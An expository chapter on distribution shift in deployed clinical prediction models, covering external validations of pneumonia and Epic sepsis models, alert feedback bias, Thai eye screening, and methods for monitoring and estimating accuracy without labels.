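For large models, there is stronger evidence that accuracy falls with the passage of time than with a change of users. The leading models of 2024 handled new arithmetic problems, while those in the 2026 comparison were less accurate about events after their cutoffs. A developer can reduce this loss of accuracy by letting the model search for current information, but the evaluator then has to test a different system. Zhao counts the prompt format, the scoring rule and the judge as part of the test distribution, so replacing GPT-4o with another judge could change the measured loss even if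 the users and the model stay the same.

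## External tests and studies of deployed systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from datasets that researchers assembled or split to study shift. Hospitals and clinics have also tested models on their own patients, sometimes while staff were already acting on the results. These studies differ in design, and so in what they can establish.

An external validation tests a finished model on data from a site that took no part in building it. The data are usually old records. Hospital B could run Hospital A's model on last year's X-rays and compare the model's answers with the diagnoses on file to measure its error rates for B's patients. But an archive leaves out much of daily work, such as blurred X-rays that a technician deleted and retook.

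A before-and-after study compares the same place before and after some event, such as the start of a pandemic or the day a hospital switched its model on. It can show that accuracy or the number of alerts changed, but it is weaker evidence of the cause, since patients, staffing and record-keeping may all have changed in the same months.

In a prospective field study, the model makes predictions for new patients as they arrive. During a silent run, staff don't see its output, so the model can't influence the outcomes that researchers later use to score it. When staff do see the output, the study also captures slow connections, missing data and alerts that nobody acts on. To show that the model makes patients better off, either kind of study needs a comparable group whom doctors treated without it.

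### A pneumonia model that recognized the hospital

The closest real equivalent of the Hospital A and B example is an external validation by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and measured AUROC on patients whom the networks had not seen:

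| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH model scored 5.5 points lower at Mount Sinai than at NIH, and the Mount Sinai model scored 8.5 points lower at NIH than at Mount Sinai. Both also scored somewhat lower in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so chance could explain those drops.

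The 0.931 is the most misleading result in the table, although it looks like the best, because a model can score well on the pooled test set just by recognizing the hospital. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. AUROC is the share of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the sick patient gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. In nearly three quarters of such pairs from the pooled test set, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A rule that scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image ranks all those pairs correctly without using any information about the lungs. Most of the other pairs come from a single hospital, so the rule scores them as ties. Zech and colleagues calculated an AUROC of 0.861 for this rule.

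Within each hospital, the network trained on data from both hospitals did about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. In Indiana, it did better than either single-hospital network. The fall from a pooled score of 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana therefore mostly shows that the pooled score was inflated, and is little evidence that the model got worse in Indiana.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient revealed the hospital in some images, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify it. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatients from its emergency patients without a single error. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images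 with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

To test whether the networks used this information, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% overall. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, AUROC was 0.739 on new patients pooled from both hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, AUROC rose to 0.899 on pooled patients but was 0.641 in Indiana. This is much better evidence of a shortcut than the first comparison, because the researchers changed only the link between hospital and disease. However, the margins of error for the two Indiana figures overlap, so the size of the drop there is uncertain.

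The hospitals differed in several ways. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners used on inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients, and this difference in patients caused label shift. There was also concept shift, because Mount Sinai's labelling software followed a looser rule than the other sites and counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. The scanners' marks on the images added covariate shift, and the model could use them as a shortcut because they were linked to pneumonia. Zech and colleagues could not measure how much each difference contributed.

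### The Epic sepsis model and its developer's reply

Hundreds of hospitals relied on the Epic Sepsis Model, whereas none relied on those pneumonia networks. The model is part of the medical records software that Epic Systems sells. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. The first version of the model was a logistic regression that calculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic built it using records from three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

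*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospitals from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With an alert at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, of which 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two thirds of the total. Only 183 of the 843 were patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so a doctor would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

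Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. The company said that Michigan had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital has to tune the threshold for its own staff. It also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

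The argument about the threshold is a fair reply to the complaint about false alarms. It doesn't apply to the AUROC, which covers every possible threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases the model already missed. Identifying the 183 patients is a real benefit, but its value depends on what else the staff could have done in the time it took to check nearly 7,000 alerts.

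Most of the disagreement between Epic's and Michigan's results comes from how they defined sepsis and which scores they counted. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Michigan used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted.

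Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so its score jumps at 12:15. If the records date the sepsis to 3 p.m., a careless evaluator will credit the model with almost three hours' warning. A later Michigan study removed this advantage more thoroughly by using only data from before patients with sepsis had any tests or treatment. The model then did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

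The gap of 13 to 20 points between Epic's figures and Michigan's is a poor measure of distribution shift. Patients and recording practice differed between the sites, but the evaluators also changed the definition of Y and when the model had to predict it. Michigan's figure of 0.63 is still closer to what a hospital needs to know, because an alert has little value once treatment has begun.

### The same model with other definitions and other patients

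Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the definition alone can do. They ran the second version of Epic's model silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024, for 198,494 patient visits, and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
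|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 |

The 9-point range is as large as the losses Zech and colleagues found between hospitals, although here the model and the patients were the same. If one hospital had used SEP-1 and another the Adult Sepsis Event definition, a reader comparing their results might have concluded that the model generalized poorly.

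A different mix of patients has a similar effect. About two thirds of these visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. A model can easily rank a patient with a sprained ankle below one with sepsis. AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, compared with 0.89 among all patients. A hospital could report either number for the same model, depending on which patients it included.

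The mix of patients probably matters for the first version of the Epic sepsis model too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. This is subpopulation shift if the model does equally badly on such patients at every hospital. A new site can check by comparing the model's performance on similar groups, for example its own inpatients and inpatients elsewhere. It can also train a model on its own records, as Koh and colleagues recommended, to see whether better performance on those patients is possible.

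### Alerts that change the outcomes

A deployed model can change the outcomes used to evaluate it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) analyses the case where doctors respond to an alert and prevent the outcome it predicted.

Here is an invented example. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 will deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100, and doctors treat everyone it flags. The treatment prevents half of the 80 deteriorations:

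| | Without treatment | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 60 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Share of alerts that are right | 53% | 27% |

The model predicts as well as before, and its use has spared 40 patients harm. Yet it looks much worse in the records, and would look worse still if the treatment were more effective. An evaluator might therefore try to fix it unnecessarily or switch it off.

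Ansari and colleagues derive a correction. Let D be deterioration, A an alert, and CE the change in the overall rate of deterioration that the model causes:

share of alerts that would have been right = P(D|A) − CE / P(A)

In the example, P(D|A) is 40/150, or 26.7%, and P(A) is 15%. The model lowered the rate of deterioration from 10% to 6%, so CE is −4%. The formula gives 26.7% + 4%/15% = 53.3%, the correct figure.

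Nobody observes the 10%, so the researchers estimate CE from how many more patients receive the treatment and how well the treatment works. This requires data on every factor that affects both who gets the treatment and who deteriorates. They have shown that the correction works in simulations, where they could guarantee that they had these data. A hospital could instead withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients and score the model on those patients, but that is hard to defend once doctors rely on the alerts.

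In sepsis, the bias can also make a model look better than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can turn a false alarm into a recorded case. Whether feedback raises or lowers a model's score depends on whether the staff's response tends to create the recorded outcome or prevent it. Silent runs like the one at Mass General Brigham avoid both problems.

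### Later versions, and a model that moved well

Epic released its second version in 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with an ensemble of decision trees and allowed each hospital to adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied it in live use at four American health systems, with 227,091 patient encounters. Both versions scored the same patients, but only the new one sent alerts:

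| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, range over the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second row uses thresholds that catch 60% of cases. These thresholds ranged from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected. The second version still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

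The new version's alerts may have influenced who met the definition of sepsis, which would bias the comparison with the silent old version in its favour. The researchers think this effect was small because the rate of recorded sepsis did not change. They excluded patients who met the definition within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. In Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total.

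Every site had also adjusted the model to its own records beforehand. The study is therefore good evidence that local training works, but it provides little evidence about how well a fixed model performs at a new site. As of August 2025, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues, 95 organizations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health in North Carolina, has been tested more directly. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, applied it to 205,005 emergency department visits at another organization, Summa Health, in 2020 and 2021. AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites, a strong result for data from two years of the pandemic. However, emergency departments are probably the easiest setting for such a model. At Mass General Brigham, the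 second version of Epic's model predicted sepsis within eight hours with an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and a photograph of the back of the eye can reveal the damage in time to treat it. Thailand has far fewer eye specialists than its diabetic patients need, so Google and the Thai health ministry tried a deep-learning system in local clinics.

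For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. Their main result is therefore a description of what went wrong rather than an error rate. The system rejected photographs below a certain quality, which the clinics often could not reach. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images in the Thai programme, and lists poor lighting, weak internet connections and disrupted routines among the problems.

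In the prospective study *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease, judged against retina specialists. Specialists also checked every image during the study as a safeguard.

The two results are compatible because a system can be accurate on the photographs it reads and still reject many others. If the system rejects the photographs of 390 patients out of 1,000 and is right about 95% of the rest, about 580 patients get a correct reading, and 390 need another photograph or a trip to a specialist. In the prospective study, 31.5% of patients were referred, some because their images were unreadable.

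The nurses took the photographs under different conditions, but the patients' eyes had not changed in any way that should alter the correct diagnosis, so this is covariate shift. The quality filter rejected photographs that the model might have misread, which is safer but shifted the burden onto nurses and patients. External validation on an archive of good photographs would not have revealed this problem.

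The problem also occurs in wealthier countries. At Temple University in Philadelphia, photographs from nine primary care practices were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics, according to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*.

### Decline over time

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic changed hospitals within weeks. Researchers counted the Epic model's sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals in four American health systems in the months before and after the pandemic began. Alerts rose sharply, even though the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and had fewer patients (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

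The study counted alerts but did not measure accuracy, so the model may have become more or less accurate. Severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis, but the earlier Michigan figures suggest that more sepsis is unlikely to fully explain the increase in alerts. In Michigan, the first version flagged 33% of hospitalizations with sepsis and 17% of those without. At those rates, the share of patients with an alert could have risen from 18% to 25% only if half of all patients had sepsis. A large increase is more likely to mean that the two rates had changed.

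There are at least two plausible reasons. Patients recovering from planned surgery, many of them low-risk, were no longer on the wards, which is subpopulation shift. A new viral infection was also now often the cause of fever with rapid breathing, which is concept shift if the hospital's definition of sepsis excludes such patients.

Slower changes are harder to identify. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, a 2026 study of a model that predicts death after surgery, found that AUROC dropped modestly on new patients, though performance remained high. The original data included both outpatients and inpatients, but the new test covered only inpatients. Death is probably harder to predict for inpatients, so the change in patients may explain some of the drop. Dutta and colleagues looked for drift week by week over nearly six months and found none.

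*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) argues that every prediction model has an expiry date because patients, treatments and record-keeping keep changing. That is a sensible default assumption, but these studies don't suggest any particular date. A model can go six months without measurable loss and then fail within a month, so hospitals need a way to detect decline as it happens.

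### Animals at new cameras

Wildlife monitoring avoids some of these complications. The camera-trap model in WILDS, for example, lost 16 points of macro F1 at new cameras.

The label "leopard" means the same thing at every camera, and animals don't behave differently because a computer has labelled them, so two of the confounders in the sepsis studies are absent. The background, lighting and angle changed (covariate shift), and so did the species that walk past (label shift). The third confounder remains, since some of the new cameras may have had worse views. This was also an external test on stored photographs, so it does not show how much the mistakes would harm a survey in which people check the uncertain labels.

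### Are field losses smaller than benchmark losses?

Taken at face value, the hospital losses are smaller than those on several benchmarks. Points of AUROC and points of accuracy are different units, though, and a coin toss scores 50% on one task and close to zero on another. One rough way to compare them is to ask how much of a model's lead over guessing disappeared:

| Comparison | Before | After | Share of the lead over guessing that was lost |
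|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, NIH model at Mount Sinai (AUROC) | 0.750 | 0.695 | 22% |
| Pneumonia, Mount Sinai model at NIH (AUROC) | 0.802 | 0.717 | 28% |
| Tumour tissue at a new hospital, Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 93.2% | 70.3% | 53% |
| ImageNetV2, best model on the original test (accuracy) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 13% |

The pneumonia models' drop in performance falls between those on the two benchmarks. Camelyon17's test hospital had the most distinctive slides of the five hospitals, so a smaller drop between two ordinary hospitals is roughly as expected. Epic's sepsis model is not in the table because its definition of the outcome changed along with the patients.

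AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, which suffered much more. The pneumonia models still ranked patients reasonably well at the other hospital, but their probabilities were close to useless there. The slope of a calibration plot should be 1, but Zech and colleagues report 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model at NIH and 10.4 for the NIH model at Mount Sinai. A hospital that kept the old threshold would have found that it worked much worse than expected, and ImageNet-style comparisons of accuracy would not reveal this problem.

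### How often deployed models fail

None of these studies shows how often models fail in use. The first Epic model is one of the most thoroughly tested in medicine, but its external tests cover a small fraction of the hospitals that installed it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC in those tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The tests also come mostly from university hospitals with research staff, where patients tend to be sicker than average.

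Selective publication can greatly distort the apparent failure rate of deployed models. Suppose 1,000 models are in use and 50 of them fail badly. If researchers write up one failure in five but only one success in a hundred, the journals will contain 10 failures and about 10 successes. A reader would put the failure rate at about 50% when it is 5%. Selective publication can also make failures look rarer than they are, since a developer that tests its own product has little reason to publish a bad result.

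Even a random sample of deployed models would give a fair estimate only if every site defined the outcome the same way and had the same types of patient. Wong, Currey and colleagues point out that hospitals commonly install sepsis models without validating them on their own patients. Many failures may therefore go unrecorded, even by the hospital itself.

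## Monitoring a model when correct answers arrive late or never

Suppose Hospital B has used the pneumonia model for a year. It has all of yesterday's X-rays and the model's output for each, but correct diagnoses take longer. A radiologist may confirm a case days later, and the hospital can't score a prediction that a patient will die within two weeks until the two weeks are over. Most patients the model classified as healthy will never have that result checked.

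The hospital wants to know whether the model's inputs have changed and whether its performance has fallen. It can detect many changes in the inputs from unlabelled data, but measuring performance requires labels or an assumption in their place.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test compares a reference set of cases with a recent set. It calculates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if both sets came from the same distribution. For a single number such as age, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every age, it compares the share of patients in each set who are that age or younger, then takes the largest difference. With 100 patients in each set, a difference of about 19 percentage points raises an alarm at the usual 5% significance level.

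An X-ray has far too many pixels for this to work well directly. With K separate tests, a standard precaution is to require significance at 5%/K in each, which makes small changes hard to detect. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of reducing an image to a few numbers before testing. They used two collections of small images and simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating pictures, removing most of a category and so on. These are some of the detection rates:

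| New images available | Raw pixels | A classifier trained to tell old from new | The model's own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 21% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 51% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 67% | 79% |

The model's predicted probabilities for each category worked best overall, and a hospital can store them at almost no cost. With them, the test detected 54% of large shifts from 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect the same share of small ones. Nearly all of these shifts were synthetic, so the rates are a poor guide to how quickly a hospital would notice a new scanner.

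### Harmless alarms and invisible failures

A significant result means that the two sets probably differ, but the difference may not matter. If the share of women among B's patients rises from 50% to 51%, a test with 100,000 patients in each set will almost certainly detect it, even though the model may be just as accurate as before.

Rabanser and colleagues found two such cases in existing image collections. The first collection contains photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. They trained a classifier on views from one half of the rotation and evaluated it on views from the other half. Their shift test detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy didn't fall. The second collection is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose standard training and test sets are supposed to be alike. The shift test detected a difference between them, partly because the sixes in the training set lean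 slightly to the right, but this didn't reduce accuracy either.

A concept shift, by contrast, can make more of a model's alarms wrong without changing its inputs or outputs. As before, suppose the model flags 140 of Hospital B's 1,000 patients, including 45 of the 50 with pneumonia. The hospital then starts to require a positive laboratory test for the diagnosis, and 20 of the 50 test negative. If the model flagged 18 of those 20, the share of its alarms that are right drops from 32% to 19%. The X-rays are the same and the model still flags 140 patients, so no statistical test on inputs or outputs can detect the change, however many patients it includes.

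An alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to collect labels. Rabanser and colleagues suggest starting with the cases that a classifier most confidently identifies as new. If the model is wrong about many of these, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. But because these cases are chosen for being unusual, the model's accuracy on them may be well below its accuracy on all recent patients. The method also can't help when the inputs haven't changed, because there are no unusual cases to choose.

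### Why unlabelled data don't determine accuracy

The same unlabelled data can support two different estimates of accuracy. In the earlier example, the model flagged 260 of 1,000 patients at Hospital A. Of those flagged, 80 did not have pneumonia, and the model missed 20 patients who did. At Hospital B, it flags 14% of patients. Suppose Hospital B can analyse only the flags.

Under covariate shift, flagged patients are as likely to have pneumonia at B as at A, and so are unflagged patients. B's error is then

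0.14 × 80/260 + 0.86 × 20/740 = 6.6%

Under label shift, the model's error rate is 10% among both sick and healthy patients, as it was at A, so its overall error rate at B is also 10%. B's estimate of accuracy is 90% under this assumption and 93.4% under the other, and B can't tell from its data which is right.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with perfect knowledge of A's labelled data and B's inputs, nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy at B without assumptions that also determine how labels relate to inputs at B. Anyone who knew that relation could write down the best possible classifier for B, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier. Practical methods therefore have to rely on some regularity that happens to hold for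 many real shifts.

### Average Thresholded Confidence

The method that Garg and colleagues propose, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), uses the model's confidence in its answers. On labelled cases from A, it finds the threshold that leaves a share of cases above it equal to the model's accuracy. It then estimates accuracy at B as the share of B's cases above the same threshold. Here is an invented example with ten cases from each hospital:

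| Case | Confidence at A | Correct at A? | Confidence at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | yes | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.97 | yes | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.95 | yes | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.92 | no | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.90 | yes | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.86 | yes | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.81 | yes | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.74 | yes | 0.66 |
| 9 | 0.65 | no | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.58 | yes | 0.55 |

The model is right on eight of A's ten cases, so eight must lie above the threshold, and 0.70 works. Six of B's ten cases are above 0.70, so the estimated accuracy at B is 60%. The method needs only the number of cases below the threshold at A to match the number of errors, and they can be different cases. Here the model was wrong in case 4, which is above the threshold, and right in case 10, which is below it.

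Averaging the model's confidence at B would give an estimate of 77%. But this model is overconfident, since its confidence at A averages 84% and it was right only 80% of the time there. Ten cases are far too few in practice, since a threshold of 0.73 fits A's data equally well but would lower the estimate for B to 50%.

Garg and colleagues report that their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on new versions of ImageNet's test set. The error was 1.6 points for product reviews from new users, 2.7 for satellite images and 7.1 for toxic comments. It ranged from 7 to 18 points when each category in the new data contained kinds of object that were missing from the training data, as when a model must recognize dogs of breeds it has never seen.

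ATC's estimate is correct only if the share of B's cases above A's threshold equals the model's accuracy at B. Garg and colleagues prove that this holds in a simple setting where a shortcut becomes more or less reliable. It can fail there if the reliable feature changes too. For example, the estimate can be too high if none of B's patients have the very clear shadows that some of A's patients had. ATC also fails under the new laboratory requirement, because the model's confidence stays the same while its accuracy falls.

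### Agreement between models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use several models instead of one model's confidence. Two models agree on a case if they give the same answer, whether or not it is right, so measuring agreement requires no labels. As earlier comparisons showed, models' ordinary and shifted accuracies often lie close to a straight line on the probit scale. Baek and colleagues found that when they do, agreement between pairs of neural networks usually follows almost the same line:

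Φ⁻¹(agreement at B) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement at A) + b

Φ⁻¹(accuracy at B) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy at A) + b

B can therefore find a and b from agreement and use them to predict accuracy. Suppose the three possible pairs of three models agree on 90%, 85% and 80% of A's patients and on 80%, 73% and 66% of B's. The best-fitting line has a = 0.97 and b = −0.40. For a model that is 92% accurate at A, it predicts 83% at B. A refined version that also uses how often each model agrees with the others at B usually predicts accuracy a little better.

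Baek and colleagues compared this refined version with ATC. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images, later years | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Animals at new cameras | 12.1 | 5.0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 11.9 | 5.5 |

According to the paper's introduction, the prediction error is at most 2 points where the line holds, but CIFAR-10.2 is an exception. On that dataset, the slope was 0.84 for agreement and 0.77 for accuracy, so the prediction was off even though both fits were nearly perfect.

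Users can check part of this method's assumption without labels. For the camera-trap animals and the tissue slides, agreement did not follow a clear line (R² was 0.42 and 0.23), so a user would have known not to trust the estimate. But the check can't detect a concept shift. If B changes its definition of pneumonia and nothing else, the models agree exactly as often as before, so the line fits perfectly and the method predicts no loss of accuracy.

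The method is also hard to apply to software that hospitals buy. It needs at least three models. A developer can use copies of one network saved at different points in training, which gave average errors of 2.2 points on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and 3.6 on ImageNetV2, but a hospital usually has only the finished model. The two lines also matched only for neural networks, so the method would not suit a logistic regression like the first Epic sepsis model.

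According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), researchers have mostly studied performance estimation under strong assumptions about the source of the change, but patients and data quality can change together. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces MOVAL, which reuses a calibration setting learned on labelled data. MOVAL worked reasonably well when the scanner, protocol or site changed, but the paper offers no guarantee for other shifts. The paper recommends manual review or more labels if the estimated accuracy falls below an acceptable level, different confidence scores disagree or the estimated disease rate changes substantially.

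### How many labels a direct check needs

The alternative is to label a random sample of recent cases. If the model is right on a share p of n cases, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a measured accuracy of 90%, this gives the intervals below. The last two columns are for a group that makes up 5% of patients, assuming the model is also 90% accurate for that group.

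| Labelled cases | Interval for all patients | Cases from the group | Interval for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84–96% | 5 | too few for the formula |
| 1,000 | 88–92% | 50 | 82–98% |
| 20,000 | 89.6–90.4% | 1,000 | 88–92% |

The group's interval is about 4.5 times (√20) as wide as the interval for the whole, so a simple random sample has to be 20 times as large to measure the group as precisely. With five cases, even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 48%. Deliberately drawing extra cases from the group, and giving them less weight when calculating overall accuracy, requires far fewer cases in total.

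When a model's accuracy is 90%, an estimate from 100 random labels is off by 2.4 points on average, slightly worse than ATC on the easier shifts above. On the tissue slides, where accuracy was closer to 70%, such an estimate would be off by 3.7 points on average, compared with 5.5 and 11.9 for the label-free methods. The labels would also reveal a concept shift if the people labelling use the new definition. So a hospital that can get 100 correct diagnoses a month has little reason to rely on a label-free estimate.

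To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 85%, a hospital needs about 315 labelled cases. If it runs a test every week at the 5% level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. Sequential tests correct for this repeated testing. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a sequential test with a method that needs fewer true labels. A second model predicts the labels of all recent cases, and a few true labels are used to correct for its mistakes. Suppose the predicted labels imply that the monitored model has an error rate of 7%. If its error rate on the cases with true labels is 3 points higher than the predicted labels imply for those cases, the corrected estimate is 10%. The more accurate the second model is, the fewer true labels the method needs.

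All this arithmetic assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) points out that labels are often available only for people selected by an earlier decision. If B orders a CT scan only for patients whom the model flags, it will learn about false alarms but never about missed cases. The problem is worst when no radiologist reads the images. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026), a British article, suggests that radiologists could read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. The sample would have to be large, because misses should be rare. If the AI misses disease in one of every 200 of these X-rays, an audit of 300 has a 22% chance of finding none of the misses.

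### Monitoring in hospitals

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested shift detection on records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Like Rabanser and colleagues, they ran tests on the model's outputs. They simulated deployment by going through past records in order.

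The shift test raised no alarm when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, but it did when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests. The change was in the doctors' habits rather than in the patients, but it lowered AUROC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The shift test detected no shift during the COVID-19 pandemic when the researchers pooled the whole period, but it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they used a moving window of 14 days. Pooling probably diluted a short disruption. But a short window contains fewer patients, which makes small changes harder to detect.

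Subasri and colleagues also retrained the model whenever the test raised an alarm, which worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. They report that the retrained model's AUROC during the pandemic was 0.44 higher than that of an unchanged model. An improvement is believable, but one this large seems implausible and needs confirmation, since the unchanged model could then have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing.

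Monitoring in daily use has found more mundane failures. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Weekly counts revealed that two of them had stopped running. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. In the other, changes to the computer system had cut off the images. A shift test on the algorithm's inputs would have had no data to test. For three algorithms that outline organs or other structures, the clinic also keeps the outlines as corrected by staff, who thus produce labels as part of their ordinary work.

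*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organization after deployment. Calibration often worsened before the systems' ability to rank patients changed. Missing and late input data gave early warning, while monitoring based on outcomes was delayed until the records arrived. This makes sense because a risk score computed before the blood results arrive uses less information, even if the patients are the same. The study covers only four anonymous systems and reports associations, so it can't show how often missing data cause a decline. But counting missing values takes little effort, and a hospital can do it from the first day.

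### What regulators ask for

On September 30, 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for comments, due by December 1, on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. It was interested in "strategies for identifying and managing performance drift", including detecting changes in inputs and outputs (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). It also asked which metrics and time periods to use and what role expert review should play, according to the law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

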